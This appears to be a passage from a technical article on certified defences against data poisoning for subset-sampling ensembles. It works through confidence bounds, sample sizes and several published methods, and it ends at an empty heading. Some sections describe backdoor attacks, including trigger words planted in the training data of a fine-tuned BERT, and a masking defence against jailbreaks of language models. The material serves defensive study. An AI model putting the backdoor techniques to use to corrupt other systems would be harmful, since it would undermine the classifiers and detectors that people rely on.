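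The proof therefore supports 99.8 percent confidence for the published federated results, not the stated 99.9 percent. Halving alpha restores the original level. For the 1,000-phone ensemble, this does not weaken the results on the inputs with the strongest votes. Each test input in that experiment has a permitted error of 10⁻⁷ because of the number of inputs. The table compares the three methods and the version with half the alpha when every sampled vote is for y.

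| Method | Permitted error per bound | Votes used for the bound | Lower bound on p_y | Certified size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No division | 10⁻⁷ | 500 | 0.9683 | 60 |
| Alpha halved | 5 × 10⁻⁸ | 500 | 0.9669 | 60 |
| Alpha divided among ten labels | 10⁻⁸ | 500 | 0.9638 | 60 |
| Separate samples, 50 votes to choose the label | 10⁻⁷ | 450 | 0.9648 | 60 |

The valid methods change the bounds so little that there is no good reason to leave alpha undivided. On inputs with closer votes, these small changes will sometimes reduce the certified size by one or turn a certificate into an abstention.

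The formal guarantee in both papers has a second weakness. In words, Cao and colleagues and Jia and colleagues both limit the probability that the procedure returns a wrong certificate. Their formulas limit the probability that a certificate is wrong *given that the server did not abstain*, which is a much stronger guarantee. The method supports only the weaker one. In the tied example, the server abstains 99.8 percent of the time, but every certificate it returns is wrong, so the conditional probability of an error is 1. The method therefore limits how often wrong certificates occur, but not the share of issued certificates that are wrong.

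### One set of sub-models for every test input

MNIST has 10,000 test images. Training 500 new sub-models for each image would take five million training runs, so the server uses the same 500 for every image. It then needs a guarantee that covers all the images together, because even small chances of error on each image add up.

Both papers use the *Bonferroni correction*, so with d test inputs, the server computes each input's bounds with alpha/d instead of alpha. For an alpha of 0.001 and 10,000 images, alpha/d is the 10⁻⁷ in the table. If the method also divides alpha among c labels, each bound uses alpha/(c·d).

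The votes on different images are not independent, because they come from the same sub-models. If the server happens to draw unusually many subsets that produce good classifiers for the digit 4, the counts for many images of a 4 will all be too high. The correction is still valid, because the probability that at least one of two errors occurs is the sum of their probabilities minus the probability that both occur. Ignoring the last term can only make the answer too large, so the sum is an upper bound for two errors, and likewise for 10,000, however the errors are related.

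If two images are identical, their certificates are wrong in exactly the same runs, so the probability of at least one error is 10⁻⁷, while the correction adds the two probabilities to get 2 × 10⁻⁷. The sum would be exact if the two errors could never occur together. Proving that all 10,000 errors were independent would lower the total only from 0.001 to 0.0009995.

Under the resulting theorem, the probability that at least one of the d inputs gets a wrong certificate is at most alpha, provided that the bounds account for the choice of label. In *FLCert*, Cao and colleagues interpret an alpha of 0.001 as one run in 1,000 with at least one wrong certificate, where a run is the whole procedure, including drawing the subsets and training the sub-models. This is an upper limit, and the true rate is usually lower because the Clopper–Pearson bound is conservative.

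Randomised smoothing usually comes with a weaker guarantee, which covers each input separately. Voráček gives an alpha of 0.001 and 100,000 noisy copies per input as standard practice. Over 10,000 inputs, this alpha allows an average of ten wrong certificates per run. If the inputs share their sub-models, the errors could be concentrated in a few runs. For example, 999 runs out of 1,000 could have no errors while all 10,000 certificates are wrong in the remaining run, which is still an average of ten per run.

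A per-input guarantee is enough for someone who cares about one particular prediction. Certified accuracy counts certificates across the whole test set, so the joint guarantee suits it better. The same certificates determine the whole certified accuracy curve, so if none of them is wrong, the curve is correct at every m. The number of points on the curve therefore requires no further correction.

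The number d must count every input the guarantee is meant to cover, and the operator must fix it before computing any bounds. A system that will certify a million predictions after deployment needs to divide alpha by a million from the first prediction.

### Trying several settings on the same test set

The theorem covers a single run with k, N and alpha chosen in advance. Both papers plot certified accuracy for several values of each. The confidence level of 1 − alpha applies to each curve separately. For five separately sampled curves with an alpha of 0.001, the probability that all five are correct is only guaranteed to be at least 99.5 percent.

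This is harmless for a curve whose settings were fixed beforehand. It matters when an operator tries five subset sizes on the test set and publishes only the one with the highest certified accuracy. As with the choice of label, that size may have come out highest partly because chance inflated its vote counts. The probability that the published results contain a wrong certificate can then be as high as 0.5 percent, even though the limit for each run was 0.1 percent.

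Dividing alpha by the number of settings as well as by d solves the problem. With five settings, the lower bound for a unanimous vote of 500 falls from 0.968 to 0.965. The operator can also choose k on a separate set of inputs and then draw new subsets for the final run, since the old ones influenced the choice of k. This keeps all of alpha for the final run but requires more training. Using separate inputs also prevents the operator from tuning the system to the correct labels of the test set.

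Changing N midway causes a similar problem. An operator who sees too many abstentions with 500 sub-models may want to train another 500 and recompute the bounds from all 1,000 votes. If they would have stopped at 500 after a better result, the procedure has two chances to produce a wrong certificate. As Voráček describes it, the first bound has already used up the allowed failure probability. Discarding the first 500 votes and starting again doesn't help if the operator would repeat this until the result looks good.

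An operator who plans to check the votes twice can use half of alpha for each check, and confidence sequences extend this to checking after every vote. Raising alpha after seeing the results does less harm, provided that the votes stay the same. Suppose an operator is disappointed by the bounds for an alpha of 0.001 and recomputes them from the same votes with 0.01. The lower bound for 0.001 is never above the one for 0.01, so whenever it is wrong, the one for 0.01 is wrong too, and the operator can still claim 99 percent confidence. If the second calculation uses newly drawn votes, the two permitted error probabilities add up to 1.1 percent.

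## How the number of sampled sub-models limits the certificate

Even if every sampled subset votes for y, some of the subsets that were not drawn may vote against it. If 3.2 percent of all possible subsets vote against y, the chance that 500 random draws miss all of them is 0.968^500, or about one in ten million. Cao and colleagues permit this error per image, so with 500 draws their lower bound on p_y cannot exceed 0.968, however good the sub-models are.

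### The cap under a unanimous vote

With N unanimous votes and d test inputs, the lower bound on p_y is

(alpha/d)^(1/N).

For the 1,000 phones, this is (10⁻⁷)^(1/N). The upper bound on p_z is 1 minus the lower bound on p_y, so the condition for certifying m malicious members simplifies to

lower bound on p_y > ½ + s(m),

where s(m) = 1 − C(n−m,k)/C(n,k) is the share of subsets that contain at least one of them. The largest m that passes this test for a unanimous vote is a cap on every certificate the ensemble can issue.

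| Sub-models sampled (N) | Highest possible lower bound on p_y | Highest possible certified size |
|---|---|---|
| 24 | 0.511 | 1 |
| 43 | 0.687 | 20 |
| 100 | 0.851 | 42 |
| 500 | 0.968 | 60 |
| 1,000 | 0.984 | 63 |
| 2,000 | 0.992 | 65 |
| 5,000 | 0.997 | 66 |
| All subsets | 1 | 66 |

Certified accuracy must therefore reach zero by 43 malicious clients with 100 sub-models and by 64 with 1,000, just as it reaches zero at 61 with 500.

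Adding sub-models brings quickly diminishing returns because the gap between the unanimous bound and 1 is roughly ln(d/alpha)/N. In this setting that is 16.1/N, so doubling N halves the gap. Going from 100 to 500 sub-models adds 18 phones to the cap. The next 500 sub-models add three phones, and adding the last three takes about 3,500 more sub-models.

### The smallest useful sample

Turning the same condition around gives the number of sub-models needed to certify m malicious members with a unanimous vote:

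N > ln(d/alpha) / −ln(½ + s(m)).

With m = 0, the denominator is ln 2 and the formula gives N > 23.3. An operator who trains 23 sub-models or fewer will therefore abstain on every image, even if all the votes agree. With 24, a unanimous vote is enough for a certificate, which also covers one malicious phone.

Under the published procedure, certifying 20 phones takes 43 unanimous votes, certifying 40 takes 91, certifying 60 takes 427, and certifying 66, the ideal ensemble's maximum, takes 4,480. Halving alpha accounts for choosing the label from the same votes. This raises the first two minimums from 24 and 43 to 25 and 45 but does not change the caps for 500 and 1,000 sub-models.

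The minimum number of sub-models can rule out sampling in small federations. Suppose an operator wants each client to take part in only one sub-model on average, so that clients do no more training runs than for a single model. That allows n/k sub-models, which is 100 for the 1,000 phones, enough for a cap of 42. For the 30 people in the activity-recognition experiment, with subsets of two, it is only 15. With about 2,575 test examples and an alpha of 0.001, certifying a prediction requires at least 22 unanimous votes, so an ensemble of 15 would never certify anything.

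### When the votes are divided

Most images do not get a unanimous vote, and for these the bound tightens much more slowly. Seferis and his co-authors derived a convenient approximation while studying how many noisy copies of an input randomised smoothing needs. As Seferis, Kollias and Cheng (2024), in *Estimating the Robustness Radius for Randomized Smoothing with 100× Sample Efficiency*, show, the Clopper–Pearson lower bound falls short of the true probability p, on average, by about

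z·√(p(1 − p)/N).

Here z is the number of standard deviations above its mean that a normal variable exceeds with the permitted error probability. For an error probability of 10⁻⁷, z is about 5.2.

Since z grows roughly as the square root of ln(d/alpha), the shortfall is of order √(ln(d/alpha)/N). Hoeffding's inequality, a standard limit on how far an average can deviate by chance, implies that the Clopper–Pearson bound is at most √(ln(d/alpha)/(2N)) below the observed vote share. The maximum shortfall is 12.7 percentage points with 500 sub-models and 9.0 with 1,000. Halving the shortfall takes four times as many votes, or twice as many if the vote is unanimous.

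The approximation is useful for planning but unsafe for certificates because it can overstate the lower bound. If y gets 375 of 500 votes, the approximate bound is 0.649, while the Clopper–Pearson bound is 0.640. If the vote is unanimous, p(1 − p) is zero, so the approximation gives no shortfall.

Exact Clopper–Pearson bounds for the 1,000 phones give the following certified sizes. The last column assumes that the same share of all possible subsets votes for y and that all other votes go to z.

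| Share of votes for y | N = 100 | N = 500 | N = 1,000 | N = 10,000 | All subsets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 percent | 42 | 60 | 63 | 66 | 66 |
| 90 percent | 18 | 36 | 40 | 47 | 49 |
| 75 percent | abstain | 14 | 18 | 25 | 28 |
| 60 percent | abstain | abstain | 1 | 7 | 10 |

With 500 sub-models, a label with 90 percent of the votes keeps about three quarters of its ideal certified size, a label with 75 percent keeps half, and a label with 60 percent gets no certificate.

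Inputs with a small margin suffer most because the bound has to fit between the vote share and the threshold. To certify m members, the lower bound must exceed q = ½ + s(m). If y has a vote share of p, the number of votes needed is roughly

N ≈ z²·q(1 − q)/(p − q)².

Halving the distance between the vote share p and the threshold q quadruples N, the number of sub-models needed. For 20 malicious phones, q is 0.684. Clearing that threshold takes 43 sub-models if the vote is unanimous, about 110 if 90 percent agree, about 1,300 at 75 percent, and about 22,000 at 70 percent.

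The server also needs many more sub-models to issue any certificate when the top label's vote share is just above one half. A label with 60 percent of the votes needs about 700 sub-models to avoid abstention, and a label with 51 percent needs about 68,000. Below one half, sampling more sub-models doesn't help unless the server bounds the runner-up's vote share separately.

In randomised smoothing, Seferis and colleagues found that using ten to 100 times fewer samples commonly reduced the certified distance by only about 20 percent. Researchers in that field typically start from 10,000 to 100,000 noisy copies per input, whereas subset ensembles usually start from far fewer sub-models. For an image whose predicted class receives 90 percent of the votes, going from 10,000 sub-models to 1,000 reduces the certified size from 47 to 40, a loss of 15 percent. Going from 1,000 to 100 reduces it to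 18, a loss of more than half.

### Why alpha matters so little

Alpha and d affect the bounds only through the logarithm of d/alpha. Making alpha ten times smaller raises this logarithm from 16.1 to 18.4. The operator can then keep the same unanimous bound by increasing N by one seventh, from 500 to 572.

Dividing alpha by 10,000 test images therefore lowers the cap for 500 sub-models only from 64 to 60. Certifying a million predictions rather than 10,000 lowers it by only one more, to 59.

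Tightening or loosening alpha itself has a similarly small effect:

| Alpha for the whole test set | Permitted error per image | Cap with 500 sub-models |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 10⁻⁵ | 62 |
| 0.01 | 10⁻⁶ | 61 |
| 0.001 | 10⁻⁷ | 60 |
| 0.000001 | 10⁻¹⁰ | 58 |

Lowering the confidence level from 99.9 to 90 percent adds two phones to the certificate, which is too small a gain to justify weakening a security guarantee. The confidence level matters somewhat more when votes are divided, because the shortfall grows in proportion to z, which rises from about 4.3 at the top of the table to 6.4 at the bottom. Even so, reducing alpha 100,000-fold widens the shortfall by only about half.

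### Accuracy, abstention and certified size

Increasing the number of sub-models, N, makes the sampled vote more reliable, reduces abstentions and raises certified sizes, but these improvements occur at very different values of N. Suppose 60 percent of all possible subsets vote for an image's correct label, y, and 40 percent vote for z.

| Sub-models sampled (N) | Chance that z wins the sampled vote | Chance of abstention | Certified size if y gets exactly 60 percent |
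|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2 percent | 99.9 percent | abstain |
| 500 | 3 in a million | 78 percent | abstain |
| 1,000 | less than 1 in a billion | 13 percent | 1 |
| 10,000 | negligible | negligible | 7 |

With 100 sub-models, the most frequent label is right 98 percent of the time, but the server almost always abstains. With 500, the server practically never picks the wrong label but still abstains in most runs, because a certificate requires at least 309 of the 500 votes to be for y and the expected number is 300.

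An operator who cares only about ordinary accuracy can therefore stop sampling sub-models early. Extra votes bring the sampled vote closer to the ideal ensemble's, but they can't correct predictions for images that the ideal ensemble gets wrong. Correcting those requires better sub-models, trained on larger subsets or with a better method.

Certified accuracy at zero malicious members can rise with N even if the predicted labels hardly change, because a larger N may let the server certify more of the labels it already predicted correctly.

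### What happened when researchers varied N and alpha

The original experiments, from 2020 and 2021, are consistent with this arithmetic. Cao and colleagues trained ensembles of 100, 500 and 1,000 sub-models on MNIST, with the subset size fixed at ten phones and alpha at 0.001. Each sub-model was a small convolutional network trained for 3,000 rounds, and in each round every phone in the subset took five steps on its own data. Certified accuracy rose substantially from 100 to 500 sub-models but only marginally from 500 to 1,000. They concluded that an operator does not need to train a very large number of models.

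The vote share needed to certify a prediction against 20 malicious clients helps explain the difference. It is 91 percent with 100 sub-models, 79 percent with 500 and 76 percent with 1,000. Going from 100 to 500 sub-models therefore certifies images with vote shares between 79 and 91 percent, while going from 500 to 1,000 adds only those between 76 and 79 percent. The published 88 percent certified accuracy at 20 malicious clients means that at least 395 of the 500 sub-models voted for the correct label on 88 percent of the test images. A larger sample could help only the remaining 12 percent, and the ensemble misclassified some of those.

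Cao and colleagues repeated the comparison on the activity-recognition data, using subsets of four people. With subsets of this size, a certificate can tolerate at most four malicious people out of the 30, even with exact label probabilities. The unanimous-vote formula gives a maximum of three with 100 sub-models and four with 500. Doubling the ensemble again could help examples with divided votes but could not raise the maximum above four.

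Jia and colleagues varied N and alpha for bagging on MNIST and CIFAR-10, with defaults of N = 1,000 sub-models and alpha = 0.001. Certified accuracy increased with N and alpha, though they describe it as relatively insensitive to alpha.

At the default settings, with 1,000 unanimous votes and a permitted error of 10⁻⁸ per bound, the maximum certified size is 1,300 on MNIST, with lists of 30, and 65 on CIFAR-10, with lists of 500. A unanimous ideal ensemble reaches 1,370 and 69. Raising alpha from 0.001 to 0.1 would add only 17 examples to the MNIST maximum, about 1 percent.

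The 91.1 percent certified accuracy at 100 poisoned MNIST examples comes from sub-models trained on lists of 100 examples each. A unanimous vote of 44 sub-models would be enough to certify an image at that level, but images with divided votes need more. If all the remaining votes go to one other label, 1,000 sub-models can certify an image when at least 737 of them agree. With exact label probabilities, a share of about 65 percent would be enough, so images with shares between 65 and 74 percent lose their certificates at this level only because of sampling.

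More recently, Rose and Oprea trained 10,000 sub-models for each MNIST ensemble and 1,000 for each CIFAR-10 ensemble, again dividing an alpha of 0.001 among labels and test inputs. For plain bagging on MNIST with lists of 100, increasing the number of sub-models from 1,000 to 10,000 raises the cap by 5 percent, from 393 poisoned examples to 412. Exact probabilities would give 414. The larger sample helps more when votes are divided, since the shortfall shrinks by a factor of about three.

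### What the extra votes cost

Training time depends on N multiplied by k, since each sub-model trains on only k members. This total can be small for bagging with short lists. For example, a thousand lists of 30 MNIST examples contain 30,000 examples, half as many as the full training set. One pass over all the lists is therefore less work than one pass over the full training set, although each sub-model may need many more passes than an ordinary model.

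Harder tasks need longer lists, so each sub-model takes more compute to train. With lists of 500 examples on CIFAR-10, a thousand sub-models process 500,000 examples per pass, ten times the size of the training set. In one of their main experiments, Rose and Oprea used lists of 100 for the 10,000 MNIST sub-models and lists of 1,000 for the 1,000 CIFAR-10 sub-models. Each ensemble processed a million training examples per pass, and every sub-model made 200 passes. Rose and Oprea list the need to train thousands of models as a limitation of their method.

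The sub-models do not depend on one another, so an operator with enough hardware can train them at the same time. Jia and colleagues noted this and ran their experiments on a server with eight graphics processors. Rose and Oprea wrote an implementation that trains many networks in parallel, but they had to replace a standard component of the CIFAR-10 network to make it compatible.

In federated learning, the clients do much of the work, and going from 500 to 1,000 sub-models doubles it for each of them. The increase in sub-models raises the cap by three, and it raises the certified size by four for an image whose predicted label has 75 or 90 percent of the votes. Prediction also takes more storage and computation, because the server has to keep all N models and run each of them on every input.

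For a fixed amount of client work, the operator can also choose between more, smaller subsets and fewer, larger ones. The published ensemble has 500 subsets of ten clients, which makes 5,000 places in total. The same number of places could hold 1,000 subsets of five, with a cap of 123 malicious phones, or 250 subsets of 20, with a cap of 28. Smaller subsets raise the cap, but their sub-models are likely to disagree more often. A more divided vote has a smaller lead and a wider sampling error, and both reduce the certified size.

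A pilot run can show whether a larger sample is worth training. The operator trains perhaps 100 sub-models, measures their vote shares on inputs outside the test set, and uses the planning formula to estimate how many more inputs could be certified with a larger N. If most vote shares are above 90 percent, a few hundred sub-models will yield most of the available certificates. If many are just above the threshold for the chosen m, even several thousand may not be enough, and improving the sub-models will probably help more. As with a pilot run for choosing k, the final ensemble needs newly drawn subsets.

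## Sampling parts of the input, and combining subsets with noise

An ensemble can also use a single trained model that votes on copies of one input. Each copy keeps a random subset of the input's parts and replaces the rest with a placeholder.

In 2020, Levine and Feizi introduced *randomised ablation*, which samples random subsets of an image's pixels. RanMASK does the same with the words of a text, and PointGuard with the points of a 3D scan. *EnsembleSHAP* traces the idea to the random subspace method, which Ho proposed in 1998 to improve decision trees.

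### Counting altered pixels, words and points

A malicious member is now a pixel, word or point that the attacker has altered. The votes on copies that hide every altered part stay the same, so the inequality for drawing without replacement applies unchanged, with n as the number of parts in the input and k as the number left visible. If the attacker can also add or delete points in a scan, n changes, and the certificate requires the kind of argument used for bagging when the dataset's size changes.

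One of the test sets for *EnsembleSHAP* consists of film-review sentences of about 21 words, and the method hides 80 percent of the words by default, leaving about four. A 21-word sentence has 5,985 subsets of four words. One altered word appears in 1,140 of these subsets. With two altered words, 2,109 subsets contain at least one of them, and with three, 2,925 do, which is just under half. A unanimous vote therefore certifies the label against three substituted words.

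Longer texts do not raise this limit if the same share of words is hidden. In a 200-word review with 40 visible words, at least one of three altered words appears in 49 percent of the subsets, and with four altered words the figure is more than half. Certifying against more altered words requires showing the model less of the text, which makes its votes less reliable.

The 21-word sentence doesn't need sampling, because running the model on all 5,985 subsets gives exact label probabilities with fewer model runs than the 10,000 random votes that *EnsembleSHAP* uses for its certificates. The 200-word review has about 2 × 10⁴² subsets, too many to run in full, so its label probabilities have to be estimated from a sample. With an alpha of 0.01 divided between two labels, certifying a prediction against three altered words takes at least 524 unanimous votes.

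The researchers fine-tuned BERT, a pretrained language model, on masked sentences for ten epochs so that it could handle mostly hidden inputs. The certificate assumes that nobody poisoned this model, as it does for a pretrained network that all sub-models share.

### What a vote costs

Each of Rose and Oprea's MNIST sub-models processes a total of 20,000 examples over its 200 training passes. As a rule of thumb, training on an example takes three times as much computation as classifying one, so a vote that requires training a new sub-model takes about as much computation as 60,000 votes from an already trained network of the same size. For their CIFAR-10 sub-models, whose lists are ten times as long, the figure is about 600,000.

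A bagging ensemble is trained only once, however, and both designs need N classifications for each test input. With 10,000 votes on each of 10,000 images, classification takes 100 million model evaluations in either design, and training the bagging ensemble adds the equivalent of 600 million. After 60,000 images, classification has taken as much computation as that training. Sampling parts of the input therefore saves the largest share of computation when there are few inputs to certify.

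It also lets the operator choose N for each input. They can use 10,000 votes for an important input, or the 100,000 that Voráček describes as standard in randomised smoothing, and stop early on an easy one if the bounds allow it. Drawing a separate batch of votes to choose the label also takes very little computation.

Each input gets a fresh sample of sub-models, so one unlucky sample can't invalidate thousands of certificates at once. If alpha is 0.001 for each of 10,000 inputs, the chance of more than 25 wrong certificates is below one in 50,000. Guaranteeing that all the certificates are correct together still requires dividing alpha by the number of inputs.

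Votes again take a lot of computation when the model is a large language model, because it has to write a response for each one. One defence against *jailbreaks*, prompts designed to get around a model's safety training, hides random parts of the prompt and checks the responses for refusals. *EnsembleSHAP* used 500 votes per prompt for this defence on Vicuna-7B. For two newer attacks on GPT-3.5 Turbo, it used 200 votes and treated ten-word segments as the members.

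The defence cut the success rates of those two attacks to 10 and 2 percent. These rates were measured on old models and are not certified. A certificate against changes to a few segments would be of little use here, because the attacker usually writes the whole prompt.

### Tracing a changed label to the altered parts

An operator whose ensemble has made an error may want to know which words caused it. Standard attribution methods measure a word's importance by running the classifier on at least 1,000 variations of the text. If the classifier is an ensemble that votes over 1,000 masked copies of each variation, this takes at least a million evaluations. *EnsembleSHAP* avoids this by reusing the votes the ensemble has already cast.

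A part's score for a label is the share of subsets containing that part that vote for the label, divided by n. Suppose the sentence is "The film was truly good" and each subset has two words. Six of the ten pairs vote positive: the four with "good", plus "film truly" and "was truly".

| Word | Positive votes among its four pairs | Score |
|---|---|---|
| good | 4 | 0.20 |
| truly | 3 | 0.15 |
| film | 2 | 0.10 |
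| was | 2 | 0.10 |
| the | 1 | 0.05 |

The scores always add up to the label probability, which is 0.6 here. They rank the parts in the same order as *Shapley values*, which are a standard way to divide credit among contributors but take much more computation.

In one test on film reviews, the attacker planted a trigger word in the training data and inserted it three times into each test review. The five highest-scoring words included 89 percent of the triggers, compared with 49 percent when words were ranked by Shapley values computed on the underlying model.

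The certificate limits how well an attacker can hide changes from such an explanation. If an attacker alters at most T parts and the ensemble's label changes from y to z, the certificate guarantees that at least a certain number of the altered parts are among the e parts with the highest scores for z.

The proof relies on the attacker being able to change only subsets that contain an altered part. If z has to gain votes to win, those votes raise the altered parts' scores. Unaltered parts gain only when they share a subset with an altered one. If the smallest possible rise for the altered parts puts them above the highest possible scores for the others, the explanation must include some altered parts.

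For images, the experimenters divided each picture into 256 patches of 14 by 14 pixels and hid 95 percent of them in each copy. The paper also gives 1,024 parts for CIFAR-10, which does not fit that patch size. They used 10,000 votes per image and reported the top 5 percent of patches. The default alpha was 0.01. The last three columns show the share of altered patches that the explanation is guaranteed to include, averaged over the test images.

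| Dataset | Accuracy without an attack | 1 altered patch | 3 altered patches | 5 altered patches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 72% | 90% | 77% | 64% |
| ImageNette | 94% | 96% | 89% | 84% |
| ImageNet-100 | 70% | 86% | 74% | 63% |

These averages include images whose label the attacker could not have changed. With 13 visible patches, one altered patch appears in 5 percent of the subsets, so it can't change the label of an image whose top label leads by more than about ten percentage points. A guarantee about successful one-patch attacks on such an image covers no possible attack.

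The proof also has a gap when there are more than two labels. It assumes that z must gain at least half of y's lead, but an attacker can instead move y's votes to other labels. Suppose an image has ten parts and each subset shows only one. Three parts vote for y, two vote for z, and each of the other five votes for a different label. If the attacker alters two of y's parts so that they vote for two further labels, z leads y by two votes to one without having gained any.

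Label z now wins with two votes to one for every other label, although neither altered part votes for it. The printed theorem guarantees that at least one altered part is among the top three, but both score zero for z. This counterexample is not from the paper. It does not affect the two-label text results, but the image results need a corrected proof.

Detection also needs more votes than certifying the label. Each patch is visible in only about 500 of the 10,000 copies, and alpha has to cover all 256 patches. The bounds on a patch's share of votes can therefore be off by up to about nine percentage points, compared with 1.5 points for a label probability. This is consistent with the experiments, in which a larger N greatly improved certified detection and alpha had little effect.

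### Why add noise to a subset

A subset certificate holds however much an attacker changes each member of the set, but only if the attacker changes a small number of members. An attacker who changes one pixel in every training image affects every subset, so the certificate guarantees nothing. Bagging also gives no guarantee if the attacker changes the test input, because every sub-model receives it.

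A *backdoor attack* changes both the training data and the input being classified. The attacker might add a particular line of code to harmless programs in a training set, so that a malware detector learns to associate the line with safe software. Malware containing the same line then gets past the detector.

*BagFlip* (Zhang, Albarghouthi and D'Antoni, 2022) combines bagging with random changes to the data. For each vote, it draws k training examples with replacement. It keeps each feature of those examples with a fixed probability and otherwise replaces it with a different value chosen at random. It can change the labels in the same way. A sub-model then trains on the result and classifies a test input after the same kind of random changes.

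The noise can hide an attacker's changes. If the procedure keeps each black-or-white pixel with probability 0.8 and otherwise flips it, a white pixel appears white 80 percent of the time, or 20 percent of the time if the attacker makes it black. The alteration can therefore shift a vote's probability by at most 60 percentage points, compared with 100 in plain bagging. The limit rises to 79 points with three altered pixels and 96 with nine, so noise helps mainly against small changes.

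### Why the likelihood ratios become hard

In plain bagging, a list containing an altered example could come from only one of the two datasets, clean or poisoned, but with noise almost any list could come from either, and only its probability differs. The certificate therefore has to compare the two probabilities for every possible outcome. Zhang and colleagues illustrate this with four outcomes, relabelled here.

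| Outcome | Probability with clean data | Probability with poisoned data | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.4 | 0.1 | 4 |
| B | 0.4 | 0.4 | 1 |
| C | 0.1 | 0.1 | 1 |
| D | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.25 |

Suppose y gets 95 percent of the votes with clean data. In the worst case, these votes come from the outcomes that poisoning makes less likely. They are all of A, B and C, which make up 90 percent, and half of D, which makes up the other 5 percent. With poisoned data, their total probability is 0.1 + 0.4 + 0.1 + 0.2 = 0.8, so y still has a majority and the certificate holds. If y started with 80 percent of the votes, the same calculation would leave it with exactly half, so there would be no certificate.

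A real dataset has too many outcomes to go through one by one, so Zhang and colleagues group them by the number of altered examples in the list and by how much closer the noised data is to the clean version than to the poisoned one. Every outcome in a group has the same ratio.

For lists of 100 MNIST images with 784 pixels each, this still leaves up to 16 million groups. Some of their probabilities are too small for ordinary computer arithmetic, so the program uses exact fractions. A faster version uses only some of the groups and gives a slightly weaker certificate.

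Zhang and colleagues tested the method on image classification and malware detection. They report that it matched or outperformed earlier certified defences when the attacker changed only the training data, and outperformed them against backdoor attacks.

### A more general calculation

The grouping in BagFlip works for random replacements of discrete values, but another kind of noise or another limit on the attacker would need a new derivation. Rose and Oprea replace the list of ratios with *f-divergences*, which measure how far apart two probability distributions are. The simplest for this purpose is total variation, the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions give to any event, so it limits how much the probability of a vote for y can differ between them.

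Suppose the attacker can alter m training examples, moving each by a distance of at most ε, and the procedure adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every feature. The calculation first groups the lists by s, the number of altered examples they contain. There are only k + 1 groups, and their probabilities follow a binomial distribution. It then limits how far each group's votes can shift and averages the limits:

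shift = Σₛ P(Bin(k, m/n) = s) · (2Φ(ε√s/(2σ)) − 1),

where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below x. Label y still wins if p_y − p_z is more than twice the shift. Without noise, or with no limit on ε, the expression in the last brackets is 1 for every list with an altered example. The condition is then the counting inequality for bagging.

The table applies this formula to MNIST with lists of 100, a σ of 0.5 and a lead of 0.9. Pixel values run from 0 to 1, so an attacker limited to a distance of 1 can turn one pixel from black to white or change all 784 pixels by 1/28 each.

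| Largest change to each altered image (ε) | Largest shift from one altered image in a list | Certified size |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 68 points | about 540 |
| 2 | 95 points | about 375 |
| No limit | 100 points | 357 |

This agrees with the experiments of Rose and Oprea, who used the same list size and noise level. Their certified sizes were much larger for a distance of 1 than for unlimited changes, but the advantage had nearly disappeared at a distance of 2. The table overstates the benefit of noise because it assumes the same lead in every row. Noise makes the sub-models less accurate, and plain bagging always had the highest certified accuracy when there was no attack.

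Total variation alone gives too loose a bound when the attacker also changes the test input. If σ is 0.75 and the attacker changes only the test input, by a distance of 1, the bound requires y to have 99.5 percent of the votes, while the exact requirement is 91 percent. Rose and Oprea therefore use a family of f-divergences called hockey-stick divergences. When they can compute these exactly, the certificate is the best possible from the label probabilities alone. The method also reproduces BagFlip's certificates with less computation.

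Combining subsets with noise protects better than noise alone. An earlier defence, RAB, adds Gaussian noise to the full training set. Rose and Oprea compared RAB with their method on backdoor attacks against a classifier for the digits 1 and 7. The comparison used 10,000 sub-models trained on lists of 100 training images, with an alpha of 0.001. Changes to the training images and the test image were limited to a distance of 1.

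RAB could certify almost no predictions once more than 0.5 percent of the training set was poisoned, while the combined method still had a certified accuracy above 45 percent at 2 percent poisoning. At that level, about 260 of the 13,007 training examples are poisoned, but a list of 100 sampled examples contains only two of them on average, so the noise has to mask far fewer alterations.

Noise on the labels helped only in tasks with two labels, and it did not improve on plain bagging on the full ten-label datasets. On the same two digits, strong noise on both features and labels gave certificates for up to 3.5 percent of the training set. Rose and Oprea recommend using subsets without feature noise to defend against large changes to individual examples.

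### Noise does not change the estimation

The label probability averages over the noise, as it does over random training in bagging. If the operator draws a new subset and new noise for each vote, they can compute the bounds from the N votes exactly as before. Rose and Oprea also give the upper bound with the correct parameters, while *EnsembleSHAP* repeats the bagging paper's error.

Each independent vote needs a newly trained sub-model, even when noise is added to the test input. Running each sub-model on 100 noised copies of the input would produce more votes without more training, but those 100 votes would all depend on the same training subset. If that subset happened to produce a poor sub-model, most of its votes could be wrong together. The Clopper–Pearson bound assumes independent votes, so a certificate computed from these votes could be invalid.

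## Getting the same certificate from fewer samples

The standard procedure fixes the sample size N before the first vote and computes one Clopper–Pearson bound at the end. This bound is slightly too conservative, and a sample large enough to settle a close vote is far larger than a unanimous one needs. Most of the remedies come from randomised smoothing, where each vote is a single run of a trained model, and some are much less useful when each vote requires training a model.

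### A tighter bound from the same votes

The ordinary bound can be wrong less often than alpha permits, as in the earlier example of ten votes with an alpha of 5 percent. Voráček shows the same effect for 100 votes and an alpha of 0.001, where the error probability is zero for every label probability above about 0.93. With a good ensemble, many inputs have label probabilities in that range.

His *randomised Clopper–Pearson interval* uses the whole error allowance. The operator draws a random number W, uniformly between 0 and 1, and counts the probability of the observed result only in part:

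lower bound = inf{p : P(Bin(N, p) > x) + W·P(Bin(N, p) = x) > alpha}.

Setting W to 1 gives the ordinary bound, and any smaller W gives a higher one. For a unanimous vote, the formula simplifies to (alpha/W)^(1/N), so lowering W from 1 to 0.5 raises the bound for ten votes from 0.741 to 0.794.

When p_y is 0.8, all ten votes are for y with probability 10.7 percent. The randomised bound is then too high only if W is also below 0.466, so the overall probability of error is exactly 5 percent. Voráček proves that the error probability equals alpha for every p_y. He also proves that the bound is optimal, meaning that no other valid bound rules out a value below the true p_y more often. The proof uses the Neyman–Pearson lemma, as the bagging certificate does.

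The randomised bound helps a subset ensemble only slightly. In the example with 1,000 phones, when all 500 votes agree, the ordinary bound certifies the prediction against 60 malicious phones. The randomised bound certifies it against 61 in about 78 percent of cases, 60 in 18 percent and at least 62 in the rest. On average, it does as well as the ordinary bound would with about 33 more sub-models.

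Randomised smoothing with Gaussian noise benefits more because its certified distance grows without limit as the label probability approaches 1. This phone ensemble's certified size cannot exceed 66, however high the bound is.

The randomised bound needs no extra votes, but two operators with identical votes can get different certificates. An operator must also draw W only once, because someone who keeps drawing until W is small can push the bound as high as they like, and the guarantee no longer holds.

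### Checking after every vote

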